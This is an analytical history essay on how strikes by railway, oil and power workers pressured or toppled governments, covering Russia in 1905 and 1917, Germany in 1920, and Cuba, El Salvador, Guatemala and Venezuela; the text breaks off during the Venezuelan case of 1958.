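# Strikes by oil, rail and power workers that helped bring down governments

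## How a strike in oil, rail or electricity can threaten a government

Strikes by rail, oil, mine and power workers have several times helped bring down a government or force it to make concessions. In Russia, a railway strike in October 1905 grew into a general strike, and by the end of the month the tsar had promised a parliament with power over the laws. In the winter of 1978–79, Iranian oil workers stopped the exports that funded the Shah's state. Polish strikers won a legal independent union in 1980, lost it the next year, and struck again in 1988, the year before the Communists gave up control of the government. After other such strikes, the workers returned to their jobs and the government stayed in power.

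Oil, rail and power workers are strategic workers, meaning that much of the economy, or the state itself, cannot run without their industries. Whether they can use this to put political pressure on the government depends on how they are organised, how long the government can manage without them, and what its soldiers and police are willing to do.

### Position and organisation

Positional power is the leverage workers have because of their place in production, whatever their number or organisation. A crane driver in a port has more of it than a hairdresser in a strong union, because stopping the crane can hold up factories hundreds of miles away. Organisational power comes from many workers acting together, from unions, and from strike committees, the elected or self-appointed bodies that run a strike and negotiate for the strikers.

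Kim Moody's *In Search of Worker Strategy* (2023) traces the idea of strategic position to John Dunlop, an American industrial relations scholar who dealt with unofficial strikes as a wartime administrator. In 1949 Dunlop distinguished strategic position from skill, defining it as "sheer bargaining power by virtue of location and position in the productive process." The term "positional power" owes much to the Italian sociologist Luca Perrone and his posthumous *Positional Power and Propensity to Strike* (1983). Perrone used Italian input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other, to estimate how far a stoppage in one industry would disrupt the rest. Moody reports that industries with more of this disruptive potential had somewhat higher wages, but their workers were hardly more likely to strike. Perhaps the threat of a strike was enough to win them higher pay.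 Even so, the finding suggests that workers' political behaviour can't be inferred from their industry's economic position alone.

Erik Olin Wright's *Working-Class Power, Capitalist-Class Interests, and Class Compromise* (2000) distinguishes "structural" power, which comes from workers' location in the economic system, from "associational" power, which comes from their organisations. Beverly Silver's *Forces of Labor* (2003) divides structural power into two kinds. Marketplace power comes from scarce skills, low unemployment or the ability to live without the job. Workplace power, which is closer to positional power, comes from holding a key point in a tightly connected process. Silver's examples include railway strikes that halted whole companies because their parts had to arrive just in time. She adds that in poorer countries that depend on one or two exports, fairly small groups of workers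 in the export industry and its docks and railways have been able to disrupt an entire economy.

John Womack, a historian of the Mexican revolution, argues that workers' power comes almost entirely from their position in production. Production links many separate technologies, and workers at the links can stop everything on both sides. He treats associational power, which comes from workers' organisation, as a by-product. Katy Fox-Hodess began her research on dockworkers with much the same view but came to the opposite one in *No Magic Bullet* (2023). Colombian dockers held as strategic a position as dockers anywhere, and had a powerful national union until the state privatised the ports in the early 1990s. The union then collapsed overnight, and three decades later dockers were still struggling for basic recognition, even though their position was as strategic as before. In Portugal, dockers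 fighting an attempt to bring in non-union labour combined well-aimed strikes with a coalition that included the unemployed, and won that dispute.

Her explanation is directly relevant to strikes against governments. A strike that empties shops or strands commuters hurts other workers too, and once the public turns against the strikers, the state can repress them with less political damage. So the workers with the strongest technical position may also be the weakest politically. Womack partly concedes this, saying that if a strike takes the country by surprise and everyone opposes it, the authorities could find civilian or military replacements within the week. That seems a large concession, since workers who can be replaced in a week have very little power over a government with a month's supplies.

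### What each industry can store

Electricity leaves the least time. Supply and demand have to match continuously, and Energuide, a Brussels information service, gives the European tolerance as 0.05 hertz either side of a 50-hertz frequency. It adds that nobody can store electricity in large quantities for long. A walkout by the people who run power stations and control rooms can therefore bite within minutes if managers cannot keep the plant going. Coal miners are in a different position even where coal makes most of the power, because power stations can burn the heap in the yard first. (The political theorist Timothy Mitchell has argued that coal nonetheless gave its workers more leverage than oil did.)

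Oil can be stored, and the International Energy Agency (IEA), a body of oil-consuming countries, requires each member that is a net importer to hold stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports. The Gulf crisis of 2026 tested such stocks on a scale that no strike has approached. War in the Middle East cut exports through the Strait of Hormuz from 20 million barrels a day to less than a tenth of that. IEA members had over 1.2 billion barrels in government stocks and another 600 million that industry held under government obligation. In March the IEA announced that they would release 400 million barrels, the largest release ever. In October, seven months into the disruption, they still held roughly 1.1 billion barrels of emergency stocks, according to *IEA members support faster release of reserve oil stocks* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

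Exporters had far less time because they ran out of storage. Reuters' *Strait of Hormuz Closing Will Force Shutdown of Mideast Oil Production* (2026) cited a J.P. Morgan estimate that Iraq had about three days and Kuwait 14. Semafor's *Trapped barrels and filling storage test Gulf oil exporters* found that Iraqi output had soon dropped from 4.2 million barrels a day to around 1.7 million. Saudi Arabia, which had more storage, probably had over a month. A strike by the workers who load tankers would cause the same problem. In a country with little storage, it could shut the oil fields within days, even if every field worker stayed on the job. If the field workers went on strike instead, the port could keep loading until the tanks were empty.

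Lorries can't run on crude oil, so during a refinery strike only reserves of petrol, diesel and other finished fuels are useful.

A railway strike can leave coal at the pithead, grain at a country station and a regiment 500 miles from the capital. Transport cannot be stored in advance, so how quickly the strike hurts depends on the stocks already at the destination, such as how many weeks of flour a city holds. Lorries and aircraft have made governments, and armies above all, less dependent on railways since 1905. But these vehicles run on diesel and kerosene, so a government that uses roads to get around a rail strike becomes more exposed to an oil strike.

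### Four kinds of harm and four answers

A strike harms a government most directly by cutting its revenue. A state that depends on oil exports starts losing the income that pays its civil servants and soldiers as soon as tankers stop loading. According to The Maritime Executive, a fellow of RUSI, a British defence institute, predicted in March 2026 that Iraq would face upheaval if production and exports stopped for even a month. Revenue can fall even while petrol stations stay supplied. The Maritime Executive's *Kuwait Confirms Oil Output Slowdown as Storage Fills Up* reports that Kuwait's state oil company cut production while saying domestic supplies were assured. Strikers who refine enough for homes and hospitals but load nothing for export can likewise deprive the government of revenue while keeping more of the public on their side.

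A strike can also deprive the government's forces of fuel and transport. This matters most when protest is spread across many towns and the government has only enough reliable troops for a few of them. Opponents of the government can also see from the dark streets and silent stations that a great many other people oppose it, while its supporters can see that workers no longer obey its orders. The effect is stronger when ministers have to ask a strike committee's permission to run a hospital train.

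Finally, a strike can divide the people in charge. Ministers quarrel over whether to bargain with the strikers or shoot them, and officers wonder whether the government that protects them will last another month. Some of the soldiers, police and security agents who enforce its orders may then refuse to obey, stand aside or change sides. Only people can defect in this way, so strikes could threaten a government less if machines did most of its surveillance, policing and fighting.

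A government facing such a strike can concede, either by raising pay or by meeting the political demand. A pay rise is often tempting because it may draw away those who struck for wages and isolate the rest. The government can also replace the strikers with managers, soldiers, retirees, foreigners or hired workers, though lorry drivers are easier to replace than refinery workers.

A government can force strikers back to work. In democracies, a court or legislature may be enough. Moody recalls that George W. Bush used the Taft-Hartley Act, a 1947 labour law, to halt action by west coast dockers in 2002, and that Joe Biden's administration later denied railway workers the right to strike. Elsewhere, governments have made arrests or called up railwaymen to put them under military discipline. But soldiers can get workers into a control room more easily than they can make them run it well. When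 strikers occupy a plant, an assault also risks damaging the equipment the government wants back. Fox-Hodess describes the state as weighing the danger of lost profits if the strike continues against the danger of lost legitimacy if it crushes the strike. Crushing a strike does more damage to legitimacy when the strikers have allies outside the industry.

Finally, the government can sit tight and try to outlast the strikers.

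### How long each side can hold out

A simple formula, devised here as an illustration and not drawn from the literature, makes outlasting easier to think about. Let S be the stock of fuel that the government can reach, D the amount that essential users need each day, and R the amount that replacement crews produce each day. The government's endurance, the number of days for which it can supply those users, is then

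endurance = S / (D − R)

and once R reaches D, endurance has no limit.

A hypothetical country has 6 million barrels of finished fuel. Its essential users (hospitals, food lorries, water pumps, the army and the police) burn 250,000 barrels a day, of which the army and police use 60,000.

| Replacement output (barrels a day) | Endurance, all essential users | Endurance, army and police only |
|---|---|---|
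| 0 | 24 days | 100 days |
| 50,000 | 30 days | 600 days |
| 150,000 | 60 days | no limit |
| 200,000 | 120 days | no limit |
| 250,000 | no limit | no limit |

The first 50,000 barrels from the replacement crews extend the whole country's fuel supply by only six days, while going from 150,000 to 200,000 extends it by sixty. A small crew therefore does little to help a government keep ordinary life going, but it can produce nearly enough fuel for the army's armoured cars, so strikers may wait a very long time for the army to run out.

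In practice, governments work on every term. IEA (2025) rules oblige members to hold stocks and to keep measures ready that could cut oil demand by up to 10%. For a country that imports all its oil, a cut of that size stretches 90 days of stocks to 100. The rate at which stocks fall roughly measures the gap D − R, with ordinary demand in place of essential demand. *IEA says OECD oil stocks fall to lowest since 1990* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that world oil stocks fell by an average of 3.8 million barrels a day in the first months of the 2026 war. For electricity, S is close to zero, so there are blackouts unless the government has enough replacement output at once. It can protect barracks and ministries with diesel generators, but these need oil.

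The formula covers only fuel. A government that keeps its tanks fuelled but lets bakeries close makes the other harms worse, because soldiers' families need to buy bread. Fuel reserves also don't give the government money to pay wages.

Strikers' endurance can be calculated the same way, by dividing a household's savings by the gap between its daily spending and its remaining daily income. A family with savings worth 20 days of spending lasts 20 days without wages, or 40 if a strike fund, relatives or a vegetable plot cover half its needs. Silver counts the ability to live on something other than wages among the sources of workers' bargaining power, and this example shows why. In the invented country, strikers who can last 40 days outlast a government with 30 days of supplies but lose to one with 60. Each side therefore has good reason to attack the other's supplies, the government by seizing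 strike funds and the strikers by persuading replacement crews to go home.

### Did the strike do it?

A government can fall during a strike for other reasons. Workers are more willing to risk their jobs, or their lives, when a ruler already looks weak, so large strikes tend to come when the government has other problems too. Russia had just lost a war to Japan when workers struck in October 1905. Elsewhere, a foreign patron was withdrawing support, the treasury was empty, or crowds were in the streets before the strike began.

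Judging each case therefore means asking what would probably have happened without the strike and what else was pushing the government out. Wright similarly defines a compromise between classes by comparing it with what would have happened if neither side had conceded anything. Nobody can observe how 1905 would have gone without the railway workers' strike, so the evidence has to be indirect. Timing helps, above all whether the ruler gave way within days of the stoppage or had decided to go before it began. Records of what ministers and generals told each other also help, as do comparisons with similar protests in which the oil or the trains kept moving. A strike may decide whether a government falls, only hasten a fall that was coming anyway, or change who takes over.

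## Railway and general strikes in Russia and Germany, 1905 to 1920

In late September 1905 the Russian government seemed to be winning. Troops had shot down a workers' march in St Petersburg in January, and strikes, peasant risings and mutinies had followed through the spring and summer. But factory inspectors counted only 38,000 workers on strike in September, down from more than 150,000 in July. The British ambassador saw nothing urgent coming and asked for a rest, as John Bushnell recounts in *Mutiny amid Repression*, a history of the tsar's soldiers during the revolution. About three weeks later Nicholas II gave up his claim to make laws alone. (Russia's calendar then ran 13 days behind the western one, and the Russian dates below follow it.)

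### The October railway strike

Railwaymen won concessions in local strikes early in 1905, but the transport ministry took most of them back in March. According to an essay on the railway union in *Revolution and Politics in Russia*, the union's organisers concluded that striking line by line was useless, because higher officials could cancel whatever a local strike had gained. Delegates from ten lines founded the All-Russian Railroad Union in secret in April. In July its second congress decided to prepare a strike of the whole network for political as well as economic demands, and left the date to a small Central Bureau in Moscow, where most of the main lines ended.

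The Bureau wanted to wait for an election or for the anniversary of the January shootings. But in late September, Moscow's printers and bakers struck, and some railway workshops followed. A conference on railway pensions, which the government had called to calm the railwaymen, became a national platform for their demands. The Bureau decided to go ahead, even though Moscow's strikes were already fading and a Bolshevik call for a railway strike on 4 October had got no response.

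Shortly after noon on 6 October 1905, freight engine drivers on the Moscow–Kazan line stopped their trains. After dark, two groups of strikers went from station to station calling others out. At Perovo, where the stationmaster belonged to the union, they sent a prearranged telegram announcing that the strike had begun. Police arrested several leaders, then let them go when an angry crowd gathered outside the police station. By 10 October almost every line out of Moscow had stopped. The lines from St Petersburg stopped on the 12th, and the Siberian lines began to stop on the 14th.

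In his book *1905*, Leon Trotsky, a leader of the St Petersburg soviet (a council of workers' delegates), puts the number of railwaymen on strike at three-quarters of a million. He wrote as a partisan, but he also recorded how the strikers kept the lines shut. They let the steam out of engines, cut telegraph wires and put obstacles on the track. They usually took passenger trains as far as the nearest junction. They let trains carrying their own delegates pass, and on 11 October the only trains to reach the city of Saratov were three that carried delegates and no other passengers.

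Food prices rose quickly, and by the 11th Moscow was short of milk. *Russia*, a Press Association cable sent from St Petersburg that week, gave a food shortage in the two cities as the object of the strike. The post office had to refuse nearly all letters between cities, and payments from the provinces stopped arriving. Factories, shops, schools and law courts closed. By the middle of the month the staff of the treasury and all the ministries had also walked out, and State Bank employees had voted for an end to the old regime, with eight against.

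Rosa Luxemburg, a Polish-born socialist active in Germany, took 1905 as proof that nobody can order a strike like this. In *The Mass Strike* (1906), she argued against German party and union leaders who pictured a single disciplined rising, called by committees at the proper time. She saw the Russian strikes as "a piece of life", in which quarrels over pay turned political and political strikes set off new quarrels over pay, faster than any committee could direct them. Much of October fits her account. The first Moscow strikers were typesetters who wanted payment for punctuation marks, and the revolutionary parties, which had planned a general strike for the winter, missed the start of this one. The railway union fits less well, because it had settled on a strike months ahead, held back lines that wanted to go early, and chosen the line and the signal that would start it. Bushnell writes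 that no one planned, organised or led the general strike. That seems right about the banks and the ministries, but a few people in Moscow did plan the railway stoppage that spread to them.

### Why the tsar gave way

The government had 720,000 soldiers in European Russia who still fired on crowds when ordered, but they could not make the trains run. The army's five railway battalions there managed only a handful of trains. Earlier in the year the government had put the railways under martial law and made quitting work punishable by four to eight months in prison, but officials hardly enforced this. Technical troops kept Moscow's waterworks and St Petersburg's power station going, but this did not weaken the strike.

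The strike also held up soldiers returning from the Far East, where most of the army remained after the war with Japan. The first troops of a corps recalled to strengthen Moscow and St Petersburg left Harbin, in Manchuria, on 14 October, and the strike stopped them the next day. They were weeks from Europe, so they could not have helped the tsar that month even without the strike.

On 12 October the ministers met to discuss the railways. The war minister, Rediger, and Trepov, who ran the police, reported that they had enough troops to put down an insurrection in the capital but could not reopen even the short line to Peterhof, where the tsar was staying. The ministers told Nicholas that they did not have the men to guard the striking lines, let alone run them. Sergei Witte, just back from negotiating peace with Japan, urged him to choose between military dictatorship and reform, but said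 he did not think a dictatorship would work. Grand Duke Nikolai Nikolaevich, whom the tsar wanted as dictator, said there were too few troops.

Nicholas signed the October Manifesto on the 17th. It promised civil liberties and an elected assembly, the Duma, whose consent every law would need. The assembly he had offered in August could only have given advice. On the 18th, the railway union decided to end its strike.

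The timing strongly suggests that the strike forced the concession of a parliament. Unrest had been falling until late September, and senior officials, who had spent two months discussing nothing bolder than a proper cabinet, moved to a parliament in just over a week. Even so, Bushnell argues that the government could have outlasted the strikers. Workers in both cities began to flag on 16 and 17 October, and on the day the tsar signed, the Bolshevik leadership judged the strike defeated and warned its people in St Petersburg to prepare to flee. If Bushnell is right, the government could have held out longer than its ministers believed. They had relied on the army all year and panicked when they found a problem it could not solve. The war had made this worse, since an army at home could have guarded far more track, though it would still have been short of engine drivers.

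### December 1905: the line that stayed open

The Manifesto did not restore order. Bushnell counts at least 211 mutinies in the army and navy between 17 October and the end of the year. In late November the government turned to repression, and on 3 December it arrested the executive committee of the St Petersburg soviet. The Moscow soviet responded with a general strike from 7 December, which it hoped to turn into an armed uprising. Delegates from 29 railways agreed to join. Factory inspectors counted more than 430,000 strikers in December, compared with almost 520,000 in October.

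In December 1905, unlike in October, the line between St Petersburg and Moscow kept running. Trotsky attributes this to the mood in the capital, where workers faced a huge garrison built around Guards regiments and no more than two-thirds of the workers struck. The local railwaymen's committee hesitated, and the government used the delay to station troops along the line. A railway battalion drove the trains and officials worked the telegraph. Such crews were enough to run one guarded line of about 400 miles, though they had made no difference in October to a network of more than 40,000 miles.

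Moscow's governor-general, Admiral Dubasov, badly needed troops brought in by rail. On 2 December 1905 a grenadier regiment in the city had thrown out its officers, and no other commander would promise that his men could suppress it. According to Trotsky, Dubasov reported that he could use only 5,000 of his 15,000 soldiers. Bushnell notes that the government first sent half a regiment from Poland, but the railway strike held it up. The government then sent the Semenovsky Guards and some artillery from St Petersburg on the line that was still open, and they reached Moscow on the 15th. Workers at Tver, on the route, tore up part of the track the next day.

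On the 17th, after an artillery barrage, half the regiment broke into the Presnia district, the last stronghold of the rising. The other half shot its way along the Moscow–Kazan railway, where the October strike had begun, and killed about 150 civilians. In the city, about 700 civilians and 10 of the troops died during the rising.

Bushnell thinks the Guards' arrival mattered less than it seems. Local troops had already confined the rising to one district, and a Menshevik conference had voted on the 14th to end it because the army had not changed sides. On 7 and 8 December soldiers had chatted with demonstrators, and cavalrymen had made little effort to disperse them. After the two sides exchanged fire on the 9th and soldiers began to take casualties, the garrison turned on the insurgents. In Trotsky's account, however, the troops were exhausted and close to giving up on the 13th and 14th,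 and the news that the Guards were coming changed the mood of the whole city.

The open line probably did not decide who won in Moscow, but it gave the government a safeguard in case the garrison collapsed, and it brought the regiment that carried out the reprisals. The railwaymen had stopped most of the network, and the economy with it, but to send these troops the government needed only enough trains for one regiment. The strikers could have prevented this only by stopping the line before the troops left, and the workers in Tver acted a day too late.

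The railway union did not survive the defeat. Employers fired large numbers of its members, the government outlawed it, and troops sent along the lines summarily executed many of its supporters.

### Kornilov's troop trains, August 1917

By the summer of 1917 the tsar had fallen and the railwaymen had a legal union again, with a national executive known as Vikzhel. On 27 August General Lavr Kornilov, the army's commander-in-chief, ordered cavalry to Petrograd (formerly St Petersburg) to crush its soviet. Alexander Kerensky's Provisional Government, which had been negotiating with Kornilov, then treated him as a rebel. Railwaymen had stopped the tsar's train that March, so Kornilov's staff expected trouble on the railways and sent a railway engineering battalion with repair equipment ahead of the troops.

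Trotsky, in *The History of the Russian Revolution*, describes railwaymen tearing up and barricading the track, while their union sent armed members to guard bridges. They blocked movement to and from Kornilov's headquarters at Mogilev. Telegraph clerks held up his orders or passed copies to the committee defending the capital. Railwaymen also sent some trains down the wrong lines, which left his units scattered and out of touch with one another. The Savage Division, a force of horsemen from the Caucasus, stopped about 40 miles short of Petrograd. Its commander had promised on the 28th to shed the last drop of his men's blood, but three days later, without a shot having been fired, he was in a deputation pledging obedience to Kerensky.

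By slowing the advance, the railwaymen gave agitators time to reach the soldiers. Delegates from the soviets and nearby garrisons went among the stranded trains, and Muslim delegates spoke to the Caucasian troops. Many of the men believed they were going to put down a Bolshevik rising in the capital, and the delegates could tell them there was none. Engineers could relay torn-up track fairly quickly, but the advance was unlikely to start again because the cavalrymen no longer wanted to go.

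Kornilov's force was also weak from the start. Trotsky writes that the Savage Division had only 1,350 fighting men and was short 600 rifles, and that the plotters inside Petrograd were drunk, absent or spending the funds on dinners. Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Kornilov Affair* credits armed workers and part of the Petrograd garrison, as well as the railwaymen, with stopping him. A larger force that believed in its orders might have left the trains and ridden the last 40 miles.

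### The Kapp Putsch and the Ruhr, March 1920

In Germany's general strike of March 1920, workers likewise defended a government against its own soldiers. The Treaty of Versailles required Germany to shrink its army, and the government of the new Weimar Republic ordered the Ehrhardt naval brigade to disband. The brigade was one of the Freikorps, volunteer units made up largely of former soldiers. General Walther von Lüttwitz, the senior commander in Berlin, refused to let it go, and on the night of 12 March about 5,000 of its men marched on the capital.

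The defence minister, Gustav Noske, asked the generals to resist. Nearly all refused, and Hans von Seeckt, one of the most senior, objected to German troops firing on each other. President Friedrich Ebert and most of the cabinet fled, first to Dresden and then to Stuttgart. On the morning of the 13th the brigade took the government quarter without a fight, and Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist civil servant, declared himself chancellor.

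The same day a call for a general strike went out over the names of Ebert and the Social Democratic ministers. Carl Legien's trade union federation took up the organising, and about 12 million people stopped work. By Monday the 15th Berlin had no trams, and its electricity, gas and water were failing. Trains stopped across much of the country. This was very nearly the kind of strike Luxemburg had dismissed as a committee's fantasy, since leaders called it for one clear purpose and their members came out. (Waldemar Pabst, the officer who had ordered her killing in January 1919, was among the plotters.)

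Senior ministry officials also refused to take Kapp's orders, and the Reichsbank, the central bank, would not hand over money without a valid signature. By the 17th Berlin's security police wanted him gone too. He resigned that day and soon left for Sweden, and Lüttwitz gave up on the 18th.

Officials were refusing Kapp's orders before the strike had fully taken hold, and he would have been in trouble even without the strike because he could not draw money. But the officials' refusal alone might have weakened over time. Kapp had armed men in the ministries and, given a month, could have dismissed or frightened a few hundred senior people. He could not replace striking workers across a whole country, and each day without trains or electricity made it more obvious to waverers that he would not last. So the strike probably made him fail sooner. The lawful government also helped by continuing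 to issue orders from Stuttgart, because a clerk who disobeyed Kapp was obeying his own minister.

The army's division may have mattered more than either. Most of the generals who refused to fight Kapp also refused to fight for him. Several commanders in the east took his side, while those in the south and west largely waited or stayed with Ebert. If the whole army had backed Kapp, it could have guarded the power stations and arrested the union leaders. It might still have failed to run the country, but the coup would have lasted longer than five days.

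Events in the Ruhr, Germany's main coalfield, support this view. Strikers there had armed themselves against the putsch and driven out Freikorps and army units, and they did not disarm when Kapp fell. Their "Red Army" had at least 50,000 members, many of whom wanted the mines in public ownership and the right-wing units disbanded. The restored government negotiated with the moderates, then sent in more than 45,000 troops, including the Loewenfeld naval brigade, which had backed the putsch less than three weeks earlier. By 6 April the rising was over, and more than 1,000 rebels and roughly 500 soldiers, Freikorps men and police were dead. The miners were as important to the economy as they had been in mid-March, but the rest of the country had gone back to work, the civil service was obeying its ministers, and the army, which had refused to fire on Ehrhardt's men, was willing to fire on miners.

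## General strikes against Latin American rulers, 1931 to 1977

In July 1931 the engineers of Santiago, Chile's capital, voted to stop work from the following Monday and cut off the city's light and water. President Carlos Ibáñez resigned before that Monday. His government had just suspended payment on its foreign debt, and two cabinets had resigned within two days. Doctors, lawyers, teachers and bank clerks were already on strike, and the shops were shut. It was rumoured that railwaymen would also strike on the Monday, but no working-class strike had begun.

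In *Insurrectionary Civic Strikes in Latin America* (1990), the historian Patricia Parkman counts 11 presidents who left office after what she calls civic strikes between 1931 and 1962, and at least four who survived them. In a civic strike, people of many classes stop their normal activities together for one political aim. Students started more than half of these strikes. Shopkeepers and professionals usually followed, and manual workers joined later, if at all. The manual workers who joined were most often bus and tram crews, railwaymen and dockers. Because so many groups stopped at once, it is hard to tell whose absence worried the ruler most, as in Germany in 1920.

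### Cuba, August 1933

Gerardo Machado won the presidency of Cuba in 1924 and later had the constitution changed to lengthen his term. Students opposed him for years, and the ABC, a secret society of young professionals, waged a two-year campaign of bombings and assassinations. The ABC suspended the campaign in July 1933, when the American ambassador, Sumner Welles, began to mediate between Machado and the opposition.

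Late that month Havana's bus drivers struck over their own demands, and intercity drivers joined them in support. On 1 August soldiers fired on demonstrators in Havana and killed two. Taxi drivers and tram conductors stopped work the next day. By the 4th the dockers had walked out and lorry drivers had stopped delivering ice, milk and bread. Machado signed an edict calling the transport strike "a seditious movement" and threatened martial law, according to the Ashburton Guardian's *Strike in Havana* (1933). The national labour confederation called a general strike from the 5th. Trains stopped in eastern Cuba on the 6th, and staff of the treasury, sanitation and communications departments walked out on the 7th.

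Havana ran short of petrol because garage owners stopped selling it on 3 August and the next day turned away fuel lorries escorted by soldiers. The government kept the power workers from walking out by confining electricity and telephone company staff to their workplaces and putting soldiers around the power and water plants. It could not confine the telegraph operators because the police failed to round them up. By 10 August Havana had no milk or ice and very little food, and hotels were rationing their guests.

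An introduction to the Communist Party of Cuba's (1933) manifesto of 3 August credits the party and the labour confederation with influence over the bus drivers' strike. But when the confederation agreed around 9 August to end the general strike in return for concessions to the unions, the workers refused to go back. By then the police had fired on a crowd that had taken to the streets after a false report that Machado had resigned. Parkman dates the shooting to the 7th and puts the dead at about 20, while the U.S. Naval Institute's *United States and Latin America*, written soon afterwards, reports 30 dead on the 9th.

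Welles had meant to ease Machado out slowly and by constitutional means, but he feared the strike might turn into a revolution, and on 6 August he proposed that Machado leave. Machado answered on the radio that he would resist American intervention. In *The Ambassador in Cuba (Welles) to the Secretary of State*, Welles complained to President Franklin Roosevelt that Machado's supporters were telling Cuba's Congress that Welles was acting without Roosevelt's approval. Their effort suggests that American backing for the proposal carried some weight.

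On 11 August the main army units in Havana demanded Machado's resignation, and he left the country that day or the next (accounts differ), about a week after the general strike began. Parkman thinks the officers were protecting their own position. They feared that the United States would land troops or that Welles would arrange a settlement at the army's expense, and a longer strike might have brought changes far more radical than a new president. The Auckland Star (1933) reported that air corps officers told Welles that Machado's proposed successor, General Herrera, was also unacceptable.

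Transport workers began the crisis and did most to make it urgent by cutting off the city's food. But the strike removed Machado only because it changed what Ambassador Welles and a group of colonels thought was in their interest. Without the strike, Machado would probably still have gone, though months later and on better terms, since Welles was already looking for a way to get him out.

### Cuba again, March 1935

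Nineteen months later Cubans held a strike that was at least as complete, but it failed. Fulgencio Batista, who had risen to command the army after Machado's fall, now ran the country, although Carlos Mendieta, a civilian, was president. Students and teachers struck in February 1935 and called for an end to military rule. In early March the ports shut, buses and trams stopped, and walkouts paralysed ten of the twelve government departments. Eight ministers resigned. Trains in the east stopped on 10 March, and the electricity workers, whom Machado had locked in, walked out the next day.

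Within two days everyone was going back to work. Troops took over a railway, kept electricity workers under guard and forced some public employees to work at gunpoint. The government dissolved striking unions and threatened death for anyone complicit in interrupting light, water or food supplies. Security forces murdered opposition activists. Machado's government had tried several of these measures, but far less thoroughly.

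Parkman finds it hard to explain this case by the strike's size and looks instead at what the officers stood to lose. In 1933 they could drop the president and keep their privileges. In 1935 the strikers were trying to remove the army itself from power, so the officers saw it as "them or us". The Dominican strike of 1961 supports this reading. Dominican officers also feared what the opposition would do to them, and President Joaquín Balaguer agreed to leave only after heavy American pressure, with warships off the coast.

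The comparison is about as close to an experiment as these cases come. Both strikes took place on the same island and involved many of the same unions, but the electricity strike got under way only the second time. The added disruption did not help the strikers once the enforcers were fighting to keep their own careers.

### El Salvador and Guatemala, 1944

General Maximiliano Hernández Martínez had ruled El Salvador since December 1931. A few weeks after he took power, his forces massacred thousands of people following a peasant rising. In early 1944 he arranged another term for himself. On 2 April, Palm Sunday, he was at the beach when the air force and a large part of the army rebelled. He got back to San Salvador, and loyal troops put down the revolt by 4 April. Parkman lists 14 executions by firing squad by 24 April, while *La sombra del martinato* (Monterrosa Cubías, 2019), a history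 of the regime, gives 11.

On 24 April, the day three more officers died, university students declared a strike. With others, they organised a *huelga de brazos caídos* ("strike of fallen arms"), in which people would stop working until Martínez left. On 5 May doctors, lawyers, pharmacists and justices of the peace stopped work. All the banks and most of the shops in the capital closed. Most of the cabinet advised Martínez to resign, but he went on the radio that evening and refused.

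The American ambassador, Walter Thurston, cabled a list of the strikers to Washington on the 6th. His cable, *The Ambassador in El Salvador (Thurston) to the Secretary of State*, included every school and business, several public offices, the British-owned railway and the office workers of the light and power company. The American-owned railway was still running. Neither Thurston nor Parkman mentions the people who ran the generators, so the electricity seems to have stayed on.

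Thurston wondered how long the strikers could bear the cost. Employers paid their staff for the enforced holiday and gave money to the organisers, which is help that few industrial strikers get. Martínez tried to split this alliance with radio speeches attacking the rich and praising the poor, but the shops stayed shut.

On 7 May a policeman shot a teenager dead, and angry crowds filled the streets. The strike committee formed a 50-strong force to prevent reprisals against the police, according to the International Center on Nonviolent Conflict, an American research and teaching organisation. The cabinet decided to resign, telling Martínez that it could not support armed force against civilians. On the 8th a huge crowd gathered outside the National Palace, the buses disappeared and the second railway stopped. Martínez resigned that day after long negotiations, three days after the shops closed,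 and left the country on the 11th. (The International Center on Nonviolent Conflict dates the resignation to the 9th, when the legislature accepted it.)

The sources disagree about whether Martínez still had the army's support. Time magazine reported that month that the army had deserted him. Monterrosa Cubías writes that he still had its support and chose not to use it. According to Parkman, Martínez may have doubted the army's reliability, and police were releasing the strike organisers they caught, but Martínez refused when the army's chief of staff suggested firing on the crowds. He said afterwards that a movement of women and youngsters offered no target for a soldier. Thurston had heard renewed reports of disaffection in the ranks.

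Monterrosa Cubías seems closer to the truth than *Time*. The officers most likely to desert Martínez had tried in April and were dead, in prison or abroad. A general had also offered to shoot, which suggests he was still loyal. This makes El Salvador a good example of what Gene Sharp, a theorist of nonviolent action, calls accommodation, in which a ruler who could still fight decides it is better to give way. Sharp distinguishes this from nonviolent coercion, in which the ruler has no choice left. Martínez's own judgement therefore mattered a great deal. In 1932 he had justified killing on a vast scale as a defence against communism, but Monterrosa Cubías points out that by 1944 the United States was the Soviet Union's ally and the strikers were quoting Roosevelt.

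They got less help from Roosevelt's diplomats. The strike committee asked for foreign help in settling the conflict, but Thurston would not even call a meeting of the ambassadors. *The middle men* (van den Berk, 2012), a study of American diplomats in Central America, recounts that he had warned in January that Washington's habit of praising democracy while refusing to intervene encouraged both dictators and their opponents. American pressure, which had mattered so much in Cuba, therefore does not explain the result here.

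The railway workers' strike also explains little of Martínez's fall. They walked out after the bank clerks and doctors, and the second railway stopped only on the day he resigned, when his ministers were already leaving him. The general strike removed Martínez but left most of his officers in place. His war minister took over and promised elections, but in October a coup installed Colonel Osmín Aguirre. Gade (1944), in *The Chargé in El Salvador (Gade) to the Secretary of State*, reported declining the new president's invitation to the palace because going might have implied recognition. Monterrosa Cubías describes the year as a crisis of succession within authoritarian rule.

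The Salvadoran example spread to Guatemala within weeks. Students there presented President Jorge Ubico with demands on 22 June 1944, and lawyers and teachers joined them the next day. On the 25th police fired on a procession of women and killed one. On the 26th Guatemala City's shops, banks, factories and market closed and the railwaymen struck. Ubico put transport under military discipline. People were already drifting back to work because of rumours that he was about to leave office when he handed power to three generals on 1 July. The generals tried to keep power, and in October a revolution removed the government that had succeeded them.

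### Venezuela, January 1958

In Venezuela the officers and the strikers worked together. General Marcos Pérez Jiménez had taken the presidency in 1952 after a stolen election, and in December 1957 he rigged a plebiscite to give himself another term. On 1 January 1958 rebel air force planes flew over Caracas and a rebel tank column left the city. The rising failed within a day or so. Martínez had shot the rebels and kept a loyal army, but Pérez Jiménez could no longer tell whether his army was loyal. On 10 January service chiefs made him dismiss his interior minister and the head of the secret police, the two men most useful to him in a crackdown.

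The Patriotic Junta, an underground alliance of four parties, called a general strike for noon on 21 January. Newspapers did not appear that morning. At noon church bells and car horns gave the signal, and shops, factories and buses in Caracas stopped. Crowds fought the police in the streets, and by some estimates about 300 people died over the following days. On the evening of the 22nd the navy and the Caracas garrison turned against the president. He flew to the Dominican Republic before dawn on the 23rd.

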